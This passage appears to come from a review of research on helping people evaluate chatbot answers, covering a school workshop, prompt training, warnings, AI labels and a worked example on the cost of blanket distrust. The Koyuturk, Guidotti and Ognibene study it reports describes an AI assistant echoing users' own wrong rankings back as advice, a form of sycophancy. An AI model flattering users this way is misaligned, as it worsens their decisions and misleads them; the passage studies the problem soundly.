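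A longer lesson with practice did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned why fluent answers can be wrong, then practiced judging answers and improving their questions. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, alongside pupils who had not attended. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these left out important information.

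Pupils from the workshop accepted the poor questions less often than other pupils did (51.5%, compared with 66.7%) but accepted the good ones almost as often. After using a poor question, they followed it up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly better final scores. The difference between how they treated good and poor questions could be due to chance, so the evidence that they became more selective is strongest for judging answers.

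The school timetable determined which classes took the workshop, so the two groups, 116 pupils in all, may have differed from the start. The workshop also covered whether an answer was good enough, not whom it served. Clerc and colleagues state that they didn't test whether pupils could detect sycophancy.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) trained people to deal with sycophancy. Sixty participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Their mistakes tended to carry over into the assistant's advice, which then made their final answers worse. After participants were trained to write prompts, the assistant copied their wrong rankings less directly, but their mistakes still affected its advice. The benefit came from getting a less sycophantic answer, which may be easier than recognizing flattery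 after it appears.

Little is known about how long these effects last. Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes right after the conversation, and the tool that marks tactics has had only a single-session test. Clerc and colleagues' two-day interval is long by comparison. Repetition may also weaken warnings. Computer users learn to ignore security alerts they see often, and they could learn to ignore a banner above every chat too.

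### The cost of suspecting everything

A remedy that makes people doubt all of a chatbot's answers also reduces what they learn from the accurate ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 90 accurate conversations and 10 misleading ones. Each accurate conversation moves the user 8 points toward the truth and each misleading one moves the user 8 points away from it, so the total gain is 720 − 80, or 640 points. A warning that halves the effect of every conversation prevents 40 points of harm but loses 360 points of benefit, which reduces the total gain to 320.

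If each misleading conversation did ten times as much harm, because it concerned medicines or life savings, the total without the warning would be 720 − 800, a loss of 80 points. With the warning, the loss would be 40 points. Blanket suspicion is therefore worthwhile where deception is common or very harmful, but it does harm where a chatbot is mostly right.

Warnings about a chatbot's bias can make people resist accurate information. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports on an experiment with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on an economic question. ChatGPT was instructed to explain the economists' view truthfully. Some participants first read that its training data leaned toward the political party they opposed. This warning made the chatbot less persuasive.

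Labels can do similar damage. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that people considered content less accurate when it carried an AI label, though the label had few wider effects. The Debrief describes an experiment in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

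Encouraging distrust can also make people perform worse. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes research by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be skeptical didn't improve their results and tended to worsen them.

Telling people about an AI's values may make them use it less even when its output isn't slanted. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people from India and the United States write short essays with an AI that suggested text. Those who first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values on matters such as religion and trust, with or without a comparison to their own, used about 20% less of its text on average. But the researchers found that most of the suggestions were neutral on those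 values. The writers had become warier of the AI in general rather than of particular suggestions that reflected its values.

In this case the wariness probably did little harm, since relying less on the AI let people use more of their own words. But it could lead a patient asking about a medicine to ignore good advice. A warning would do less harm if it appeared only where someone has a stake in the answer and identified that stake.
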